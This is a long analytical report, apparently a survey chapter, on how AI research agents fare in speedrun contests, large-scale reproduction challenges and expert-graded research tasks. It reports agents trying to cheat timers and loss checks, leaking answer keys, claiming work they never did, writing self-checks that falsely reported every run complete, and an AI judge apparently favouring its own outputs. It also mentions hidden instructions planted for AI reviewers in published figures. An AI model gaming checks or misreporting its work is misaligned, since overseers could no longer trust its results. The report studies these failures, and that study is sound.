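The 3,290 figure comes from the company's own test, but the 2,600 figure comes from a pull request that was still open, so it was a claimed record too. If that entry also needed 40 more steps under the company's test, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. If the maintainers rejected the entry, the human record would stand at even more steps and the remaining gap would be smaller.

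Fixed seeds stop an agent from choosing lucky seeds, but an agent that tests many versions on the same eight seeds will tend to keep the versions that happen to do well on them. Fable 5's improvement of 564 steps is far too large for this to explain most of it. For comparison, *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* introduces an optimizer, HyMUON, that passes the eight-run bar at 3,200 steps, 50 fewer than the leaderboard figure for the baseline. Fable 5 had an advantage because it could combine many changes.

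### METR's review of 77 records

The optimizer track was only a few months old when these agents entered it. The main track is older, and METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reviewed its history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The official history credited four of the records jointly to an AI agent and a human.

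METR's reviewer used Claude Code to help grade each record on two scales. The first was depth, or how non-obvious the idea was:

- **Breakthrough:** new research that others adopted widely. The example is Muon.
- **Deep:** a novel idea or an unexpected use of one from another field.
- **Moderate:** an adaptation that takes expertise.
- **Shallow:** a software upgrade or a change of settings.

The second scale was provenance. An idea could be invented in the speedrun, adapted from existing work with significant changes, or imported directly.

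All four agent records were rated shallow or moderate in depth, and were classed as imported or adapted. Hiverge improved the division of work between processors, and Locus and Aster sped up low-level calculations. Station, an agent from Dualverse AI, changed the learning rate and used shorter sequences early in training. It also discovered that the compiled program had not been applying one of its settings for months, which no human had noticed. That discovery was valuable even though the record did not score highly for depth.

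Most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate records, which together account for a factor of 21. The deep records and Muon contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold speedup, and invented ones 1.6-fold.

METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Four records are too few to show a difference. A third of the records since January 2025 were graded as inventions, so the chance that four picked at random would include no inventions is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The grades are also one reviewer's judgement, made with help from an AI system.

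The review gives other reasons for caution. Models may have seen the relevant ideas, or the speedrun's own code, in their training data. The official history contains only successes, so nobody can tell how many failed attempts preceded an agent's record, how much computing power it took, or how closely the human partner directed the agent. METR also questions, as others have, whether gains on a model with only 124 million parameters carry over to large ones.

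### Testing agents on the main track

In July, METR (2026) published its own test, which addresses some of these problems. It started six agents from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and gave each one 32 H100s and up to $10,000 over five days. The agents could edit only one file. A protected program kept the time and calculated the loss, because agents in earlier versions of the test had tried to cheat on both.

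All six seemed to make progress, but when METR reran their solutions more than 40 times, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8's real improvement was about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5's was about 1%.

These gains are small next to Fable 5's 17% on the optimizer track, but people had been optimising the main track for two years, and some of the code in record 78 already came from agents. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a further 1% takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at METR's assumed wage. By that estimate, Opus 4.8 was better value than a human up to about $3,300 of spending, and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300. These limits depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, and both fall below $200 if a 1% gain costs $1,000.

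The test also produced direct evidence that a model's training data can include improvements from later records. When METR started Opus 4.7 from record 12, set in November 2024, the agent wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that entrants didn't add until two records later. METR discarded those runs. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none could identify any.

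Some of the agents' failures went unseen. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of its code, mostly small changes to the same few settings. Human contributors also fail often, and the two METR interviewed said most of their time went into ideas that did not work.

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the best agents' changes. The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the ideas, but these account for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change saved time by freezing part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target, but the maintainer considered it too closely fitted to that exact target. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, which the agent had found by measuring where each training step lost time. The maintainer described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", acceptable in the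 contest but "less useful for helping out on other models".

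## Agents that check, reproduce and cite research

Few organisers can rerun every entry as often as METR did in its speedrun test. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's triage bot only flagged submissions for people to read. Agents could do more of the checking, and experiments in 2026 suggest that they do it well when they run the code. Agents that only read a paper are much less reliable.

### A preprint server for 936 agents

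The largest experiment comes from alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing preprints. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) dates the resulting paper, *A Society of AI Scientists*, to 19 November 2026. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created themselves.

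The study began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug it or edit the papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or probed open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the study's lead authors, introduced a shared server where groups of agents could upload reports and retrieve those of other groups.

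The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. They also audited one another's work by recalculating headline findings from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This check is weaker than reproducing a contest entry, because the auditors started from stored results instead of repeating the experiments. It can catch copying errors and invented figures, but not faults in the programs that produced the saved files.

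Some agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Every point on such a graph can match the output file even though the errors don't measure self-improvement.

The first laboratory had 62 agents, and 20 of them openly put right something they had claimed before their papers came out. They made 32 such corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Nobody knows how many errors they left uncorrected, so these figures are better evidence that the agents were willing to correct themselves than that their work was accurate. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which at least suggests that the agents were not hiding failures.

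### Reading a paper and running its code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its text-only referees read the papers without running anything. When they stopped because of a credit outage, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

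- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

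The text-only referees did worse in a direct test. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all drafts were broken, a draft that drew this objection would have a 52% chance (11 out of 21) of being broken, barely above the 50% chance for any draft. The editor said the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Their objections to the corrected versions had some basis, since those versions openly disclosed the limitation.

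Their criticisms may still be useful as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the major criticisms did not affect the conclusion, and a fifth of the minor ones did. An editor with only the written reviews could not have known which criticisms affected the conclusion. The test scripts could also contain mistakes, so some of the 101 overturned conclusions may have been right.

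In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used human experts to check an agent's criticisms. Their system, AuditOwl, compares a paper's claims with its code, then removes weak findings in a separate adversarial pass. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and could retrieve code for 87 of them. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers. About half of the discrepancies came with a check that a reader could run.

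Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of AuditOwl's findings. They judged two (1.7%) incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. Because the sample was small, the true rate of incorrect findings could be as high as about 6%, but the system would still be useful to a busy reviewer at that rate. These figures don't measure how many faults AuditOwl missed, so a report of no faults would be much weaker evidence than a specific criticism.

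Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the code and the paper's description. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced. These discrepancies make a result harder to check but don't mean it is wrong.

### Agents as judges of quality

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the 936 agents had produced more rigorous research than humans. Two Gemini models read 202 agent studies and matching preprints by people, without the authors' names, and scored the agents about two points out of ten higher for experimental rigour. A weakness of this comparison is that the models judged only the text and did not run any code. Maier also reports that all 21 text-only judge configurations in the study failed a simple sanity check with word-scrambled text.

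The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. So even if the judges were right, the procedure probably explains more of the advantage than the agents do.

The agents were also poor at interpreting what they found. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect, when the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Rerunning the code would not expose this mistake, because only the conclusion is wrong. Computer-checked mathematics has a similar problem. Torres mentions an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication whose formal proof did not quite match the theorem stated in the paper.

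### What a citation meant

Once the agents received the same credit for negative results as for positive ones, they cited the two equally often. This is better than rewarding only success, but a citation still doesn't show whether the citing agent had tested the work. Maier doesn't report how many agents reran a study before citing it, but other researchers could count them because the archive of code, reviews and chat logs is public.

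Citation patterns suggest that the agents seldom built on one another's work for long. Citation chains, in which one study cites another that cites an earlier one, were no deeper than in a random baseline. They should have been deeper if agents were steadily extending each other's findings. Jiang's PR h-index would not capture this, because ten submissions can each collect ten citations without anyone building on the work that cites them.

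One reason may be that the agent studies left little to build on. Their largest shared topic was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The study compared 125 agent studies on this topic with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted. Of the human papers, 90% contributed a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, and 76% included a fix that beat the strongest existing method. For the agent studies, the figures were only 20% and 11%. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agent had built itself. The comparison favours people because conference reviewers had already selected the human papers partly for novelty, but the gap is still very wide.

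Controlled trials also showed that agents clustered around whichever approach led early when they could see each other's scores. The invalid n-gram caches in Parameter Golf spread quickly in much the same way.

Public warnings can stop errors just as quickly. After one such warning, an agent withdrew its paper within two minutes. The warning worked because the editor had read the code and described a specific kind of fault. A low rating from a referee that had read only the text would have given the agent nothing to look for.

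### Why three reviewers may be little better than one

Agreement between reviewers is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Maier notes that many of the 936 agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. Two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude, so two agents picked at random would both run on Claude about 44% of the time.

Suppose each of three referees misses a certain type of error 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose that 20% of these errors fall in a blind spot that all three share, and that each referee independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each referee still misses 30% overall, but the chance that all three miss the same error is:

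0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202

This is more than seven times the previous figure. Adding a hundred more referees of the same kind would never bring it below 20%.

Agents misread null results in about 375 abstracts, which suggests how common a shared error can be. Because the agents came from one training run, they could all make this mistake without copying it from one another. Human researchers misread null results too, but they don't share their training in this way.

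Some projects try to make agent reviewers more independent. Torres describes one, MoltJournal, a preprint server by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam. It assigns reviewers from different model families where possible and publishes every review and decision, so outsiders can measure how often the families agree. Models from different families probably share fewer blind spots than models from the same family, although their developers train them on much of the same text.

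Giving agents separate roles is a weaker safeguard. In a protein-design competition, Yue Shen's team had one agent coordinate the work, another carry it out and a third review it. According to Torres, Shen found that the reviewer helped but could not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. Torres also cites cases in which researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in published figures. An instruction that deceives one reviewer is likely to deceive others that use the same model.

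Running code partly solves the problem, because a script's output does not depend on the opinion of the agent that runs it. But that opinion still affects which script the agent chooses, so two agents with the same blind spot may run the same inadequate test and get the same reassuring result.

### Reproducing a conference with coding agents

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv tried this kind of checking on the work of human researchers. They invited people to use coding agents to reproduce the main claims of papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. AlphaXiv had an interest in the outcome because it builds OpenResearch, a paper-reproduction harness that entrants could use.

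The guide for agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required roughly these steps:

1. The agent reads the paper and creates a logbook with one page for each major claim.
2. It uses the authors' code and data if they are available, and otherwise writes its own version.
3. It tests the program on a local machine, then runs at least one larger experiment on Hugging Face's computers where feasible.
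4. It records a link to that job, the type of processor, the exact settings, the scale compared with the paper and the result.
5. It publishes the scripts, logs and data so that somebody else can run them again.

The logbook software saved each command with its output and running time. An agent could run a "toy" version of an experiment, with less data or a much smaller model, only if the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible. It had to label the toy version as such. Replacing a commercial language model with a similar open one did not count as a toy version unless the paper was about that model.

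An automated judge read the logbooks and gave a verdict on each claim. Under the published rules (Hugging Face, 2026), entrants earned two points for fully reproducing or fully refuting a claim, one for a toy reproduction and nothing otherwise. Refuting a claim earned as much as reproducing it, which removed one reason to favour the paper. But an "inconclusive" verdict earned nothing, so entrants still had a reason to avoid it even when it was the honest answer.

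Human review came at the end, and only for the top entries. In *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), Hugging Face promised that staff would examine the logbooks before confirming any winners. Two special awards also required a full trace of the agent's session, which was not required for the ordinary ranking.

### What the challenge found

According to Plushcap's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days, an average of three per paper. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers at an annual event that has existed since 2018. Those papers passed a selection process and often do more than repeat an experiment, so the difference in useful checking is smaller than the difference in output, though still very large.

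The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because the authors had not released the necessary materials or the agent had tested at too small a scale.

Some of the faults were real and would have been hard for a conference reviewer to spot. Hugging Face confirmed a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the loss function in the code and the one in the theory. In another paper, padding tokens, which fill out short texts to a standard length, had distorted the evaluation. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections. But other claimed refutations turned out to be wrong when people reviewed them.

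A reply to a post by ProCreations, the runner-up on the leaderboard, gives a detailed recount of the two best entries:

| Entrant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

The leader, ai-sherpa, averaged 19 papers a day, or one every 75 minutes, so a person is unlikely to have examined each one closely. The judge did not verify 171 of its claims. Even if each of those was in a different logbook, at least 192 of its 363 logbooks had every judged claim verified. If Hugging Face counted those papers as fully reproduced, ai-sherpa could account for most of the 266 papers in that category.

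The same recount found that a single model, GLM-5.2, had judged all 6,885 records. Any blind spot in that model would therefore affect every verdict, however many different agents had done the experiments. GLM-5.2 also had to rely on the tests each entrant had chosen to run.

### A failed attempt and a refuted paper

Attempts to reproduce the same paper can fail for different reasons, and only some of those reasons count against the paper. One entrant examined a paper that claimed a certain training environment makes a model deceptive. The logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, marks the claim as inconclusive because the entrant could only send messages to a model and could not train one. The attempt is therefore not evidence for or against the claim.

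An experiment smaller than the original provides some evidence, but its results can be hard to interpret. In a collection on Hugging Face, one entrant examined a method for matching images of the same place from different viewpoints. The paper claimed that the method ranked the correct image first for 18% of queries without task-specific training, but the entrant concluded that this "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The method may not work, or it may need the full dataset.

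Even a full-size reproduction attempt can be too noisy to refute a paper's claim. Suppose a paper reports that a method adds 2 percentage points of accuracy, and an agent measures a gain of only 0.5 from three runs with the method and three without. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/3), or 1.2 points. The agent's result is about 1.2 standard errors below the paper's figure and 0.4 above zero, so it is compatible with both the reported gain and no gain. With 30 runs of each, the standard error would be 0.39, and the same gain of 0.5 would be strong evidence against the paper's figure.

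Theorems are easier to refute, because one valid counterexample is enough, but the verdict can depend on which cases an agent tests. One entrant, ProCreations, tested a corollary at the end of the corollary's range, where a parameter α equals 2/3, and found that it failed at all 60 network widths tried. Another entrant, AceVikings, tested α at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 with three widths, and dismissed a mismatch at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge marked the corollary as falsified in ProCreations' logbook and verified in AceVikings' logbook.

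Both verdicts followed from the evidence the judge had. In the words of the reply to ProCreations, the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper". In the recount, 405 claims in 240 papers had both verdicts. Another entrant's logbook had a "verified" verdict for 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations refuted.

These results therefore don't show that 23% of ICML papers contain false claims. Entrants chose which papers to examine, and Plushcap counts 242 papers on which independent teams reached conflicting results. If all of these are among the papers with a falsified or contested claim, they make up nearly half of that group. Human reviewers can still use these conflicts to decide where to look, and the logbooks usually contain enough detail to find out why the results differed.

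### What agents could reproduce in 2025

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, a paper by researchers from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, tested agents on the first 21 records from the NanoGPT speedrun. These records give 20 steps from one record to the next. The researchers dropped one step because its whole gain came from a software upgrade, leaving 19 tasks.

Along with the older record's code, the agent could receive up to three hints about what the next record had changed: pseudocode (an outline of the new program), a description in plain text, or a short imitation of a research paper. The researchers measured the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovered:

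fraction recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − next record's time)

If the old record took 10 minutes, the next record took 8 and the agent's version took 9, the agent recovered half of the speedup. An agent that changed nothing scored zero, and one that slowed the program down scored below zero.

The researchers tried four models with five search methods, including Weco's AIDE. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini generally did best with hints, and these were its results across the five search methods:

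| Hint | Average speedup recovered |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Text | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The short paper was the closest to what an agent has when a real paper comes without code, and with it o3-mini recovered at most a quarter of the speedup. Extra information could also lower the score. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. When the researchers added its documentation to the prompt, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%.

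The agents also struggled to build on their own work. In a separate test, o3-mini received all three hints but had to start each task from the code it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the speedup on the first task, 20% on the second and none on the third. This problem could not appear in the main test, where the agent started each task with the correct code.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes a coding agent that turns each of a paper's claims into a target and must save evidence for every target before it can finish. In twelve runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 targets. However, repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and differed in how closely they matched the original numbers. So a perfect score depends partly on how the agent splits up the paper, and two finished runs may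 not have checked the same claims.

A newer model's score on the 19 speedrun tasks would also be hard to interpret, because the records have been public for so long. The benchmark's developers warned that models might have seen the solutions in training, as Opus 4.7 evidently had in METR's test. An agent that remembers the solution can recover the whole speedup even if it can't reproduce an unfamiliar paper, so papers published after a model's training are a better test of its ability to reproduce research.

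## What expert graders found in agents' research

In a contest, an agent gets a score within minutes and can keep any change that improves it. Most research questions have no such score, so someone has to judge the answers. In 2026, several research groups gave agents questions of this kind, and experts either graded the results or set the grading standard. The agents did much worse than their contest results would suggest.

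### Two papers graded by the authors of the originals

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

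The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its examples. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in language model credits and additional GPU credits. It could search the web, start subagents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools.

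The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in the harness. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

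They still rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Both agents' problems began when their first ideas failed. The persona agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts don't show that success is impossible.

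The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the criticisms that the human graders made later, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, since the AI reviewers mostly rejected the papers too. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar faults, but this agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days.

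### Fifteen questions from national laboratories

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more agents on more questions in *Into the Unknown*. They worked with ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One scientist asked how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half the questions were exploratory like this one, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer them.

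Nine agents attempted every question, which gave 135 submissions. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit. Each submission had to pass three sets of conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper truthfully describes the work.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and logs contain everything the task requires.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

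None of the 135 passed all three. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, passed the first two.

The result is partly due to strict grading, because a submission had to meet every condition in a set. If a task has 30 conditions and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all 30 is 0.95^30, or 21%. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met about 84% of the conditions on completeness and sufficiency. At that rate, the chance of meeting all 30 would be about 0.5%.

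Some submissions also failed because of poor record-keeping. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate, for example because there was no timestamped plan. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, so the other 52 failed for different reasons. If agents had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions for sufficiency, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on four of its 15 questions, but five of the nine agents would still have passed on none.

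### What the integrity check tested

An AI judge compared each paper with its code and logs. It checked, for example, whether every reported number came from a recorded run and whether the program did what the paper described. It failed 114 submissions, many of them for several reasons:

| Fault | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
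| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are misreported | 15 |
| Results written into the code appear as computed | 2 |

Lee and colleagues describe the failing submissions as "not honest", but some of these faults could be careless mistakes. Fable 5 planned to test four groups of methods at two settings, but its script launched them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all runs were complete, but took the list of runs from the same script, so the program reported 41 out of 41 even though four planned runs had never started. In 58 of the 64 submissions whose logs the researchers read, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case in which an agent claimed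 success on all eight of its tasks but verification confirmed none.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and may have favoured its own work. It passed 11 of its own 15 submissions, six by its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5, and failed every submission from the other six agents. Those six would still have failed every time if they had needed to meet only 90% of the integrity conditions, so a harsh verdict on one condition per paper cannot explain their results.

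The judge's verdicts are also open to some doubt because they varied between runs. It gave the same integrity verdict in all four runs for 86.5% of a sample of 52 submissions. A Claude judge did so for 69%. Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists to read three papers written by agents for each task. The judge agreed with all 41 of their statements about whether a paper had met its goal. However, none of the questions was directly about integrity, so the figure of 114 depends mainly on the AI judge. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same submissions, explains that the judge had to justify each verdict and point to evidence, so outsiders can check its reasoning.

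The shadow evaluations seem to contradict these findings. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 questions, but Kirgis and colleagues read its logs and code and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results. They were looking for deception, while the integrity check also counted ordinary mismatches between a paper and its code. Aiden's Parameter Golf record 1736 had such a mismatch, because its published data-preparation script was not the one used to produce its scores. The main agent in the shadow evaluations also had instructions to check its subagents' work, and it caught five false or misleading results before they reached the paper.

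### A system that passed its audits

The developers of ScientistTwo, a research system from September 2026, report far better results. By their count it beat published results on 86 of 107 problems, and it passed audits that reran its code and checked its references. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), another survey, the problems, datasets and measures of success all came from published papers. AI reviewers checked the work, and people scored a subset. The test was more like a contest than a shadow evaluation, because human researchers had already chosen the problems and how to measure an answer.

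*ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an earlier system, compares 75 papers by five systems on five research tasks. It checks whether the references exist, whether the reported scores can be confirmed and whether the code matches the described method. All 337 of the ScientistOne system's references were real, all 12 scores passed, and the code matched in 14 of 15 papers. Among the other systems, up to 21% of references were invented, and as few as 42% of papers passed the score check.

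The audit was not independent, because *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) introduced both Google's system and the automated audit. A system designed to keep the evidence that an audit checks should do well on it. Keeping that evidence is useful in itself, but an audit by someone else would be more convincing. The sample is also small. A system that failed the score check 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 12 times in a row.

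Passing such an audit, like passing the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, is little evidence that the research was worth doing. The agents in the shadow evaluations supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, but the graders still gave them scores of 2 and 1.

### What automated review scores add

AI reviewers can also give a paper an overall score, as a conference reviewer would. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these scores mean. Three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, scored each paper out of ten. The three agents then scored all the papers with access to the code and logs, and two of the study's authors inspected each paper.

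| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude's papers look competitive when graded on the manuscript alone. Their average score is between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) papers that people submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. But those two averages are only 0.25 points apart, whereas the conference's human reviewers scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart.

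Zhang and colleagues also read the tool's reviews and decided whether each amounted to an acceptance. By their reading, it accepted 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. About 32% of submissions to the conference get in. A favourable review from the tool would therefore raise a paper's chance of being one of them only from 32% to 41%:

(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 0.41

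When the reviewers could see the code and logs, Claude's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Codex planned the fewest experiments and often presented its papers as pilot studies, but its numbers nearly always matched its files. Someone reading only the manuscripts could see that the work was modest in scope but couldn't check its accuracy.

Different AI reviewers with different instructions gave the second set of scores, so the fall may partly reflect that change rather than what the files revealed. Human papers didn't go through the second review, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites more direct evidence from audits of two research systems. An AI auditor detected faults, such as choosing results after seeing the test scores, far more reliably from the logs and code than from the paper. The editor of the agent-run journal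 also found serious faults by reading the code.

Human experts also find problems in papers that automated reviewers accept. In a study that both *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* and *The Agentic Scientist* describe, ten of 37 agent-written manuscripts passed an automated review. Experts then reviewed those ten and flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites evidence that AI reviewers overrate papers written by language models. A high automated score is therefore weak support for a system like ScientistTwo, and the audits of its code and references are considerably better evidence.

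### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers also have to judge ideas before anyone has run an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can do this for AI safety. In each of its 92 questions, a model is given two research proposals and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 did best with 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

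To produce the human figure, four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and where the scores differed by at least two points out of five. For each proposal, they then picked a random score from the other pair of researchers. These scores put the two proposals in the same order 77% of the time.

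Agreement was only 53% without the discussion and the filters. The final benchmark therefore consists of cases that people found relatively clear. The models had no discussion stage. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

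Fable 5's score is also close to what luck could produce. A model that guesses on 92 questions will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If ten models guessed independently, the best would score about 58% on average. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. But newer models have not improved on its overall result. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

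The results are very different when an experiment has a measurable goal. *TasteVal* (2026) gave models a fixed problem and a score to improve, and the best model designed better experiments than the human experts in the comparison. A model can apparently be good at choosing the next experiment but poor at judging which project is worth starting.

Models also have trouble producing good proposals of their own. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on research available in 2025, then compared these with papers people published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human ones on chance of success. AI proposals did worst when no human paper shared their ideas, which fits the failed search for new optimizers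 in the NanoGPT speedrun.

### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of models explains little of the gap between contests and expert grading. Fable 5 cut 564 steps from the speedrun's baseline in Prime Intellect's test, but it failed the integrity check on all 15 questions in *Into the Unknown*. Opus 4.8 made a real improvement to the speedrun in METR's test and also wrote both of the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. The tests themselves differed in several ways:

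| Test | Success defined in advance | Grader | What the grader saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | One score and a set of rules | Scoring program and maintainers | Code and logs |
| ScientistTwo | Measures from published papers | AI reviewers, with people scoring a subset | Code and references |
| *Into the Unknown* | A list of conditions from a scientist | AI judge | Paper, code and logs |
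| Shadow evaluations | Only the general standard of a conference | Authors of the original papers | Finished paper |
| TASTE | Preferences of experienced researchers | Comparison with those preferences | Proposals only |

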